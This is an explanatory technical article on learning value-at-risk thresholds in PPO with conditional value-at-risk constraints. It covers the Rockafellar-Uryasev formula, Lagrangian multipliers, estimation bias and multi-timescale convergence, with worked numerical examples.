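# Learned value-at-risk thresholds in PPO with CVaR constraints

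## Episode costs, tail averages and PPO

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also keep some cost low, such as falls, collisions or lost money. The usual formulation limits the average cost. A stricter one limits the average over only the worst episodes, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Several algorithms impose this stricter limit while training the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method. They also learn a threshold that should settle at the boundary between the worst episodes and the rest, and they penalise each episode for the cost above it.

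### What an average hides

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each possible action in every state of the environment. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters, θ. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a simulated robot's walk until it falls or time runs out. The agent receives a reward at each step, and the discounted sum of these rewards is the episode's return, D. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many safety problems also assign a separate cost to each step, and the total is the episode cost, C. If a problem has only a reward, we can set C = −D, so that a low return is a high cost.

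A policy has a distribution of episode costs, because it draws its actions at random and the environment may also respond at random. Suppose one policy has a cost of exactly 10 in every episode, while another has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 200 in the other 5%. Both have a mean cost of 10, so a constraint that limits the mean to 10 allows both. That is fine if the cost is electricity, but not if 200 stands for a wrecked robot. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) explains that it tests a CVaR constraint because a limit on expected cost does not account for the risk that comes from randomness in the system.

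### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Two measures from finance describe the bad end of such a distribution. Both depend on a confidence level α, the share of episodes that lie outside the tail. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of the cost, the smallest value that at least a share α of episodes do not exceed:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The CVaR is the average cost over the worst 1 − α of episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) writes it, in different symbols, as an average of quantiles:

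$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

As α approaches 0 the CVaR becomes the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the highest possible cost. For the two policies the numbers are:

| Policy | Mean | VaR, α = 0.9 | CVaR, α = 0.9 | VaR, α = 0.99 | CVaR, α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 or 200 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

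At α = 0.9, the second policy looks better by VaR. Its disasters are rarer than one in ten, so their size doesn't affect the 90% quantile. If each disaster cost 2,000, the VaR would stay the same, but the CVaR would rise from 100 to 1,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, consider this insensitivity a very serious shortcoming of VaR. However, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that VaR estimates are statistically more stable, and that CVaR can do worse on new data if the model of the tail is poor.

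The CVaR of 100 is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, half of which cost 200 and half 0. The common shorthand for CVaR, "the average of all costs at or above the VaR", gives the plain mean, 10, because the VaR is 0 and every episode costs at least 0. Averaging only the costs strictly above the VaR gives 200. The correct calculation includes only some of the episodes that cost 0. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's terms, it splits an atom, which is a single value that carries positive probability.

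The shorthand is exact when costs vary continuously. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses it as the definition of CVaR and introduces CPPO, the best-known combination of PPO with a CVaR constraint. The difference hardly matters for the continuous movements of simulated robots, but it can matter in a finite batch. With 25 episodes and α = 0.9, the tail holds 2.5 episodes, so the estimate adds the two highest costs to half of the third-highest and divides by 2.5.

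Setting C = −D turns the lowest returns into the highest costs, so −CVaR_α(−D) is the average return of the worst 1 − α of episodes. Ying and colleagues require this average to be at least β, which is the same as requiring CVaR_α(−D) to be at most −β. The corresponding quantile, −VaR_α(−D), is the largest return that at least a share α of episodes reach.

Papers define α differently. From here on, it means the confidence level, so α = 0.9 selects the worst 10%. Ying and colleagues use this convention in their formulas, as do Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), although their text once refers to the worst "α-fraction" of losses. Other papers use α for the size of the tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) labels the average of the worst tenth CVaR with a subscript of 0.1. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement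 Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), Zeng and Dixit warn of extreme penalties "when α is small", meaning when the tail is small.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both conventions within a few lines. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* runs Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an earlier CVaR method, at α = 0.9 and correctly calls the setting almost risk-neutral. In WCSAC, 0.9 means averaging over the worst 90%, whereas in CPPO it would mean the worst 10%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, used β for the confidence level and α for the threshold.

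### From a limit to a multiplier

The training problem is now to maximise the expected return J(θ) while keeping CVaR_α(C) at or below a limit d. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* sets d = 25 and checks the limit on 100 test episodes, so the ten episodes with the highest costs must average no more than 25. One of its methods, OQ-SAC, met the limit in four of five training runs on a simulated two-legged walker and exceeded it in the fifth, at 28.3.

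Gradient methods improve a single number and have no direct means of obeying a side condition. The standard remedy, Lagrangian relaxation, moves the condition into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the multiplier:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = -J(\theta) + \lambda\,\bigl(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) - d\bigr).$$

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and L grows without bound as λ increases. If the policy meets the limit, the maximum of L over λ ≥ 0 is −J. Minimising this maximum over policies is therefore equivalent to solving the constrained problem. Algorithms work on the reverse order, $\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\min_\theta L$. They improve the policy for the current λ, then raise λ in proportion to the excess CVaR − d, or lower it (never below zero) if the CVaR is under the limit.

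The reversal can cause problems. Suppose the limit is 50 at α = 0.9, the steady policy earns a return of 100 and the risky one earns 120. At λ = 0 the risky policy has the lower objective, −120 against −100. Its CVaR is 50 above the limit, so λ rises, and once λ passes 2/9 the steady policy has the lower objective. The steady policy's CVaR is 40 below the limit, so λ falls until the risky policy is preferred again. With only these two policies to choose from, λ never settles. The max-min value is about −108.9, which no permitted policy achieves; the best permitted policy has a value of −100.

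A neural network can vary its behaviour gradually, so the process may converge to a saddle point, where no small change in θ lowers L and no change in λ raises it. Chow and colleagues build on a theorem that a local saddle point yields a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. Their inner minimisation is over the threshold as well as θ, which lets them replace the CVaR with a simpler expression.

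Some implementations keep the multiplier fixed. For its comparison, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* ran WCSAC with λ fixed at 5. This version met the limit in every training run on only two of four tasks. A fixed weight penalizes bad tails, but it isn't adjusted to bring the CVaR towards d.

### Proximal Policy Optimization

PPO performs the inner minimisation, which is over the many parameters of a neural network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) for the ordinary problem of maximising expected return. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular algorithms that learn from fresh data they collect themselves. In each iteration, the current policy, π_old, acts in the environment to produce a batch of states, actions and rewards. The algorithm then takes many small gradient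 steps on this batch before discarding it and collecting more.

To know which actions to encourage, PPO estimates the advantage A of each one: how much better it turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A second learned function, the value function V(s), predicts the return from state s onwards. The error of that prediction over one step is

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

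where R_t is the reward at step t. If V rates the present state at 50, the step earns 3 and V rates the next state at 52, then with γ = 1 the step went 5 better than predicted. Generalized advantage estimation adds up such errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\kappa)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\kappa)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The factor κ lies between 0 and 1. Schulman and colleagues write it as λ, but it is unrelated to the multiplier. At κ = 0 the estimate uses one step's reward and relies on V for the rest. At κ = 1 it uses all the rewards the agent collected in the segment, so it relies less on V but is noisier.

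After the first gradient step the policy in training is no longer the one that produced the data. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which equals 1 at the start of the iteration and 1.3 once the action has become 30% more likely. Maximising the average of rA without any restraint would push the ratios far from 1, on the strength of data that describe the old policy only. The clipped objective takes away the reward for doing so:

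$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\bigl(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)\right].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that interval. With ε = 0.2, one action of advantage +2 and one of advantage −2 give:

| Advantage | Ratio r | rA | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
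|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | raises r |
| +2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises r |
| −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | lowers r |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | lowers r |

The gradient vanishes only when a good action has become over 20% more likely than before, or a bad one over 20% less likely. When the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient pushes the ratio back. At the first step of each iteration, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect and the update is an ordinary policy gradient step.

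Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task and scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average score was −0.39, pulled down by one task on which training left the agent much worse than random. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average was 0.82. The best alternative, an adaptive penalty on the distance between the old and new policies, reached 0.74. These results are strong evidence for using some restraint, but weaker evidence for choosing clipping over the adaptive penalty, since the gap between them is only 0.08, averaged over 21 short runs.

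Clipping also doesn't strictly limit the probability ratio. All states share the network's parameters, so gradients from other time steps can push a ratio further outside the clipping range after its own gradient has become zero. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the manual page for its teaching code, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. By default, that code takes up to 80 gradient steps on a batch of 4,000 time steps and stops early if the average divergence between the two policies grows too large. Ying and colleagues built CPPO on the same code.

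Each term in the clipped objective belongs to a single time step, and Schulman and colleagues describe updates on segments much shorter than an episode. A CVaR constraint, however, applies to whole episodes. Whether the cost of one step counts towards the tail depends on the costs in the rest of the episode, which are unknown until the episode ends.

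## Why minimising over one number gives the CVaR

The definition of CVaR is awkward to use in training, because it depends on the VaR, which moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that needs no VaR as an input. For any number η, let

$$F(\eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\eta)^+\bigr].$$

The expression (C − η)⁺ is the hinge penalty: the part of an episode's cost above the threshold η, and zero if the cost is below η. An episode that costs 60 has a hinge penalty of 30 when η = 30 and of 0 when η = 100. The formula is

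$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta} F(\eta),$$

and the VaR is a value of η at which F reaches this minimum.

### Ten episodes

Suppose ten episodes cost 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 and 100, and α = 0.8. The tail consists of the worst two episodes, so the CVaR is (60 + 100)/2 = 80. The VaR is 30, because eight of the ten episodes cost 30 or less. Each episode has a weight of 1/10, and dividing by 1 − α = 0.2 turns this into 1/2. F(η) is therefore η plus half the sum of the hinge penalties:

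| η | Episodes above η | Sum of hinge penalties | F(η) | Slope just above η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 250 | 125 | −3 |
| 10 | 5 | 175 | 97.5 | −1.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 130 | 85 | −0.5 |
| 30 | 2 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 45 | 2 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

F falls until η reaches the VaR, stays at 80 until η = 60, and then rises. Its lowest value is the CVaR.

To see why this works for any distribution, raise η by a small amount h. The first term of F grows by h. Every episode that costs more than η loses h from its hinge penalty, while the other episodes still have a penalty of zero, so the expected penalty falls by h·P(C > η). The slope of F is therefore

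$$F'(\eta) = 1 - \frac{P(C>\eta)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The slope of F is negative when more than a fraction 1 − α of episodes have a cost above the threshold η, zero when exactly that fraction do, and positive when fewer do. If costs vary continuously, the slope is zero at the VaR. P(C > η) never rises as η increases, so the slope never decreases. F is therefore convex, and any local minimum is global.

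At the VaR, q, only tail episodes have a hinge penalty. Dividing the expected penalty by 1 − α gives the average amount by which tail costs exceed q. Adding q gives F(q), which is therefore the average cost in the tail. For the ten episodes, F(q) = 30 + (30 + 70)/2 = 80.

### The same minimum as a quantile estimate

Statisticians estimate quantiles by minimising the pinball loss, which charges α for each unit by which the cost exceeds the guess η and 1 − α for each unit by which it falls short:

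$$\ell_\alpha(C,\eta) = \alpha\,(C-\eta)^+ + (1-\alpha)\,(\eta-C)^+.$$

Since (η − C)⁺ = (C − η)⁺ − (C − η), the expected pinball loss equals E[(C − η)⁺] + (1 − α)(η − E[C]). Dividing by 1 − α and rearranging gives

$$F(\eta) = \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell_\alpha(C,\eta)]}{1-\alpha}.$$

The mean cost E[C] doesn't depend on η, so F and the pinball loss have the same minimisers, and learning the threshold is a form of quantile estimation. The identity also splits the CVaR into the mean and a measure of how far the tail extends beyond it. For the ten episodes, the mean cost is 25 and the lowest average pinball loss is 11, so the CVaR is 25 + 11/0.2 = 80.

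### Flat stretches and episodes that cost nothing

In their first paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that the distribution of losses has no jumps. Their 2002 paper also covers discrete distributions, which include every finite batch of episodes. For these distributions, the minimising thresholds form an interval, which may be a single point, and the VaR is its lower end. In the ten-episode example, a learned threshold that stops at 45 gives the correct CVaR but isn't the VaR. It still selects the right episodes, since only those with costs of 60 and 100 have a hinge penalty.

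The flat stretch exists because α = 0.8 puts exactly two episodes in the tail. At α = 0.81, the tail holds 1.9 episodes, the slope between 30 and 60 becomes slightly negative, and the only minimum is at 60. The VaR has doubled, whereas the CVaR has risen from 80 to about 81.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the CVaR always changes continuously with α. They explain the difference by noting that, in optimisation generally, a function's minimum value responds much more smoothly to changes in the problem than the point where the minimum occurs. The VaR threshold is such a point, so it would jump from 30 to 60 if a slight change in the policy raised the share of episodes that cost 60 or more from just under 20% to just over it.

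In many safety problems, most episodes have zero cost. Consider again the policy whose cost is 0 in 95% of episodes and 200 in the other 5%, at α = 0.9. For thresholds below 0, the slope of F is 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. Just above 0, it is 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The slope is never zero, but it changes from negative to positive at η = 0, so the minimum is F(0) = 10/0.1 = 100. This is the correct CVaR, and no special rule was needed to include the right share of zero-cost episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that no such formula holds for the simpler averages, over all costs at or above the VaR or over only those strictly above it.

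The simpler averages are still in use. In *Adaptive Insurance Reserving via CVaR-Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Macroeconomic Regimes*, Dong (2025) trains a PPO agent to set an insurer's reserves and estimates the tail by averaging all recent shortfalls at or above their α-quantile, with α between 0.90 and 0.95. A shortfall is zero whenever the reserves cover the losses. If the quantile is also zero, every shortfall is included and the estimate is the plain mean, as in the earlier example with costs of 0 and 200.

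When most episodes have zero cost, a CVaR constraint can also reduce to a limit on the mean. If costs are never negative and at most 1 − α of episodes have a nonzero cost, the VaR is 0 and the CVaR is E[C]/(1 − α). Limiting the CVaR to d is then the same as limiting the mean to (1 − α)d. With d = 25 and α = 0.9, the mean may be at most 2.5. Among such policies, the constraint doesn't distinguish rare, high costs from more frequent, lower ones with the same mean. For example, a cost of 200 in 5% of episodes and a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes both give a CVaR of 100.

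### A wrong threshold overstates the risk

During training, η is rarely exactly at the minimum. By definition, F(η) can't be lower than its minimum, but a direct proof shows where the excess comes from. For every episode and every η,

$$C \le \eta + (C-\eta)^+.$$

For any η, the cost C of each episode satisfies C ≤ η + (C − η)⁺. When we average both sides over the worst 1 − α fraction of episodes, the left side becomes the CVaR and the right side becomes η plus the average hinge penalty in the tail. That average is at most E[(C − η)⁺]/(1 − α), because episodes outside the tail can only add to the expected penalty. Therefore CVaR ≤ F(η) = η + E[(C − η)⁺]/(1 − α) for every η.

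If the threshold η is too high, tail episodes that cost less than η count as if they cost η. At η = 100 in the ten-episode example, the episode that cost 60 counts as 100, which adds (100 − 60)/2 = 20 to the result. If η is too low, episodes outside the tail also add hinge penalties. At η = 10, the episodes that cost 15, 20 and 30 have penalties of 5, 10 and 20, which add 35/2 = 17.5.

Near the VaR, this excess is small. The slope of F is zero at q and grows at the rate f(q)/(1 − α), where f is the probability density of the cost. Adding up the slope between q and η gives

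$$F(\eta) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \approx \frac{f(q)\,(\eta-q)^2}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

Halving the error in the threshold therefore cuts the excess to a quarter. If costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, and α = 0.9, the density at the quantile is about 0.0088, so a threshold that is off by 3.4 gives an excess of about 0.5. The CVaR is 35.1 above the mean. The plain average of all costs above the same wrong threshold would differ from the CVaR by about 2.8, and it would be too low whenever the threshold was too low.

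Large errors in the threshold do more harm, especially when it is too low. The slope of F is 1 far above the costs, but far below them it is −α/(1 − α), which is −9 at α = 0.9 and −99 at α = 0.99. With the same normal costs, a threshold 20 too high overstates the CVaR by about 11, and one 20 too low by about 25. A threshold that lags behind rising costs therefore overstates the CVaR more than one that lags equally far behind falling costs.

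This one-sided error is useful in finance. Banks check their predictions of expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, against actual losses, and the check also depends on a predicted VaR. In *The minimally biased backtest for ES*, Acerbi and Szekely propose a test in which a small error in the VaR generally has a negligible effect, always on the prudent side. They derive this from the fact that expected shortfall is the minimum of a function that is minimised at the VaR.

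A cautious bound on the tail can be computed without a threshold. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use only the mean and variance of the cost and assume the worst distribution with those two values. At α = 0.9, their bound is the mean plus three standard deviations. For the normal costs, this is 60 above the mean, compared with about 35.6 for F with the threshold off by 3.4. Tangri and Calliess accept the extra caution because CVaR estimates from samples become unstable when the tail is small.

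### The opposite bias in a finite batch

The inequality CVaR ≤ F(η) is about the expectation over all episodes the policy could produce. An algorithm only has a batch, so it uses the batch average, F̂(η). For a threshold fixed in advance, F̂(η) equals F(η) on average. If we choose η to minimise F̂ on the same batch, the result is too low on average, because the minimum can't exceed F̂(q), and the average of F̂(q) over many batches is the CVaR.

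With ten episodes and α = 0.9, the minimum of F̂ is the highest cost in the batch. For normal costs with a standard deviation of 20, the highest of ten is on average 30.8 above the mean, which is 4.3 below the true CVaR. With 100 episodes, the gap shrinks to about 0.5.

This matches the excess calculated for a threshold off by 3.4, because 3.4 is also the typical error of a 90% quantile estimated from 100 such episodes. The CVaR estimate is about 0.5 too high on average when the threshold comes from one batch of 100 episodes and the hinge penalties come from a fresh batch, and about 0.5 too low when both come from the same batch. The low estimate is more dangerous because a policy that breaks the limit may appear to meet it.

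In their first paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev ran experiments that illustrate the downward bias. They built a portfolio from three assets with normally distributed returns, so they could calculate the lowest possible CVaR exactly. They then minimised F̂ over the portfolio and the threshold together, on 1,000 to 20,000 simulated returns. With ordinary random numbers, the minimum was below the true value in 9 of 15 runs. With a Sobol sequence, which spreads the sample points more evenly, it was below in all 15. The largest understatement was 8.2%, at α = 0.99 with 1,000 samples, only ten of which were in the tail. With 20,000 samples it was 0.6%. Some of this bias comes from choosing the portfolio on the same sample used to estimate its CVaR. This also happens when an algorithm improves a policy and measures its tail on one batch.

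### Dropping the minimum inside a constraint

The formula turns the constraint CVaR ≤ d into one that contains a minimisation:

$$\min_\eta F(\theta,\eta) \le d,$$

where F now also depends on the policy parameters θ. The lowest value of F is at most d exactly when some η gives F(θ, η) ≤ d. We can therefore drop the minimum and let the optimiser choose η along with the policy:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\eta}\; J(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\theta,\eta)\le d.$$

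*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method from minimising CVaR to constraining it in this way. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that both versions of the problem have the same optimal decisions, even with several CVaR limits at different confidence levels, each with its own threshold. A poor threshold can't loosen the limit, since it only makes F larger.

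Adding the constraint to the objective with the multiplier λ gives

$$L(\theta,\eta,\lambda) = -J(\theta) + \lambda\left(\eta + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(C-\eta)^+]}{1-\alpha} - d\right).$$

Chow and colleagues minimise this simpler expression over both θ and η. Its only new term is the expected hinge penalty, which is an ordinary average over episodes, so a policy gradient method doesn't have to differentiate a quantile.

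The same step works for Ying and colleagues' floor β on the average of the worst returns. With D as the return and a return threshold ν = −η, the constraint becomes

$$\max_\nu\left\{\nu - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(\nu-D)^+]}{1-\alpha}\right\} \ge \beta.$$

If some ν brings the expression in braces up to β, so does the best ν, and the maximum can go too.

The joint problem doesn't always require the threshold η to equal the VaR, however. In the ten-episode example with a limit of 90, every threshold from 15 to 80 satisfies the constraint. This range shrinks to the minimising interval, from 30 to 60, only when the limit is exactly 80. In the objective L, η appears only in terms multiplied by λ, so while λ is zero, η has no effect on L and optimising L doesn't move it towards the quantile. The learned threshold is therefore a meaningful estimate of the VaR only while λ is positive.

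### Convex in the threshold, but not in the policy

For any fixed policy, F is convex in η, so finding the best threshold is easy. Optimising the policy and the threshold together is a convex problem only under further conditions. The cost must be a convex function of the decision for each random outcome. Rockafellar and Uryasev also assume that the decision doesn't affect the probabilities of the outcomes, an assumption they call essential for their key convexity results. Their portfolios satisfy both conditions, because the loss is linear in the amounts held and the investor's choices don't affect market prices.

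Some problems with decisions over time are also convex. In *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints*, Hu, Pesenti and Shi (2026) study an investor who trades continuously and must keep the CVaR of the final loss within a limit. Wealth depends linearly on the trading strategy, so an equal mix of two strategies yields the average of their wealth in every market scenario. With convex costs and losses, the problem is jointly convex in the strategy and the threshold. If some strategy also keeps the CVaR strictly below the limit, the max-min value equals the best permitted value, whereas a gap between them can otherwise appear. Hu and colleagues can therefore optimise for a fixed multiplier and then adjust the multiplier.

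This guarantee does not extend to neural-network policies. Changing θ changes the actions and therefore the probability of each episode, and the cost is generally not convex in the network's weights. For example, a robot might have to steer around a post. With θ = −1 it passes on the left and with θ = 1 on the right, both at a cost of 0, but with θ = 0 it hits the post at a cost of 100. If the CVaR were convex in θ, its value at θ = 0 could be no more than the average of its values at θ = −1 and θ = 1, which is 0. Its actual value there is 100, even after minimising over the threshold.

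The threshold adds little to this difficulty. At any local minimum of F over θ and η together, convexity in η ensures that η is the best threshold for that policy, so F equals the CVaR. If the best threshold is unique and varies continuously with θ, the policy is also a local minimum of the CVaR. But a local minimum may be far from the best policy, and a correct threshold doesn't stop the multiplier from cycling, as it did between the steady and the risky policy.

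## The three coupled updates and their speeds

Training under a CVaR limit has to find the policy parameters θ, the threshold η and the multiplier λ together, because the best threshold depends on the policy, the best policy depends on η and λ, and the best multiplier depends on how the policy's CVaR compares with the limit. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, update all three after every batch of episodes, each at its own speed. They limit the CVaR of the same cost that the agent minimises. The journal version by Chow and colleagues allows a separate cost for the constraint, and CPPO later used the gradients from that version.

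### Three gradients

The algorithm moves θ and η down the slope of the Lagrangian and λ up it. In terms of F, which is η plus the expected hinge penalty divided by 1 − α, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\eta,\lambda) = -J(\theta) + \lambda\bigl(F(\theta,\eta) - d\bigr).$$

For the threshold, the derivative is λ times the slope of F:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta} = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{P_\theta(C>\eta)}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

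The algorithm estimates the gradient with respect to η from the share of episodes whose cost exceeds η, regardless of how far they exceed it. At α = 0.9 and λ = 2, if 15% of episodes exceed η, the gradient is 2(1 − 1.5) = −1, so η should rise.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh also count episodes that cost exactly η. This is valid because any slope between those on the two sides of a convex function's kink can serve as the derivative there. But the choice matters when most episodes cost nothing. For the policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes, the slope at η = 0 becomes −9λ instead of 0.5λ. The threshold repeatedly jumps above zero and drifts back in steps one-eighteenth as large, and the jumps shrink as the step size does.

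The policy gradient needs more work, because θ changes how often each episode occurs, not what it costs. Let ξ be an episode, P_θ(ξ) its probability and w(ξ) any quantity computed from it. Since ∇P = P ∇log P,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_\xi P_\theta(\xi)\,w(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[w(\xi)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\xi)\bigr].$$

P_θ(ξ) is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. What remains is the score function, $\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which needs no model of the environment. Applied to L, this gives

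$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\left(-D + \frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}(C-\eta)^+\right)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

Suppose α = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and η = 30, and two episodes both return 100, one with a cost of 20 and the other with a cost of 60. The first episode's weight is −100, so a descent step makes its actions more likely. The second episode's cost exceeds η by 30, so its weight is −100 + 5 × 30 = 50, and the step makes its actions less likely.

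This gradient treats η as a constant, although the VaR changes with the policy. If η is at the VaR, the gradient is still correct, because a small change in η has no first-order effect on F.

The multiplier's gradient is the estimated violation of the limit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda} = F(\theta,\eta) - d.$$

### One iteration

In each iteration, the algorithm draws N episodes with the current policy, replaces the expectations with batch averages and takes one step in each variable:

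$$\begin{aligned}
\eta &\leftarrow \Gamma\left[\eta - \zeta_\eta\left(\lambda - \frac{\lambda}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{j=1}^N \mathbf{1}\{C_j \ge \eta\}\right)\right],\\
\theta &\leftarrow \Gamma\left[\theta - \zeta_\theta\,\widehat{\nabla_\theta L}\right],\\
\lambda &\leftarrow \Gamma\left[\lambda + \zeta_\lambda\,(\hat F(\eta) - d)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

Each ζ is a step size, and Γ is a projection that moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest point in that range. If the cost per step is at most c_max, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed c_max/(1 − γ), so the threshold stays between −c_max/(1 − γ) and c_max/(1 − γ). The policy parameters stay in a bounded convex set, and the multiplier stays between 0 and λ_max.

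Take the ten episodes from before, with α = 0.8, a limit of 90, λ = 2 and a threshold that is still at 10. Seven episodes cost 10 or more, so the threshold's gradient is 2(1 − 0.7/0.2) = −5 and η rises. Meanwhile, F̂(10) is 97.5, which is above the limit, so the multiplier rises too. But the CVaR of these episodes is 80, so λ should fall. The policy step is also wrong, because it penalises episodes outside the tail:

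| Episode cost | Penalty weight at η = 10 | Penalty weight at η = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 | 200 | 0 |
| 60 | 500 | 300 |
| 100 | 900 | 700 |

The policy and multiplier updates both use the threshold, so both become inaccurate when it lags behind. Chow and Ghavamzadeh therefore update the threshold fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest.

### Why separate speeds help

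Their step sizes shrink as the iteration number k grows, under three conditions:

$$\sum_k \zeta(k) = \infty,\qquad \sum_k \zeta(k)^2 < \infty,\qquad \frac{\zeta_\theta(k)}{\zeta_\eta(k)} \to 0,\quad \frac{\zeta_\lambda(k)}{\zeta_\theta(k)} \to 0.$$

Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, each variable can move any distance. The finite sum of their squares bounds the accumulated effect of sampling noise, so that effect eventually dies out. The ratios between step sizes go to zero, which separates the speeds of the three updates.

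To see what the ratios do, Chow and colleagues rewrite a slow update in units of the fast step size. For a slow variable y with gradient estimate g,

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + \zeta_{\text{fast}}(k)\left(\frac{\zeta_{\text{slow}}(k)}{\zeta_{\text{fast}}(k)}\,g\right).$$

Because the factor in front of g goes to zero, y hardly moves in the time the fast variable needs to settle. We can therefore analyse the fast variable as if y were fixed, and then analyse y as if the fast variable were always at its resting point for the current y.

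With θ fixed and λ fixed and positive, minimising F over η is a convex problem in one variable, and the threshold converges to a minimiser. The policy is then updated as if η were always the current VaR, so for a fixed λ it descends on −J + λ(CVaR − d). When the multiplier is updated, the policy has already adapted to its current value. By an envelope theorem from economics, the slope of the minimised Lagrangian in λ is then the remaining violation, CVaR − d, because θ and η are already at their best values and changes in them have no first-order effect.

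The three speeds separate slowly. The step sizes k^−0.6 for the threshold, k^−0.8 for the policy and k^−1 for the multiplier satisfy all the conditions, but after 1,000 iterations each is only about four times the next. Reaching a ratio of 100 takes ten billion iterations. Multiplying the step sizes by different constants can separate the speeds from the start, but the guarantee concerns the limit of infinitely many iterations. Chow and Ghavamzadeh knew of no results on how fast such algorithms converge.

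### What the theorems establish

Chow and Ghavamzadeh's theorem states that the updates converge with probability one to a local saddle point of L, provided the multiplier settles below λ_max. The journal version, by Chow and colleagues, states that the policy converges to a local optimum of the constrained problem. Both papers assume finitely many states and actions and a policy whose action probabilities vary smoothly with θ. The journal version also assumes that episode length has a fixed upper bound and that some policy keeps the CVaR strictly below the limit.

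The condition on λ_max is needed because the projection can stop the multiplier at λ_max while the policy still violates the CVaR limit. Chow and Ghavamzadeh call such a point a spurious fixed point. If the multiplier converges to λ_max, their algorithm doubles λ_max and continues.

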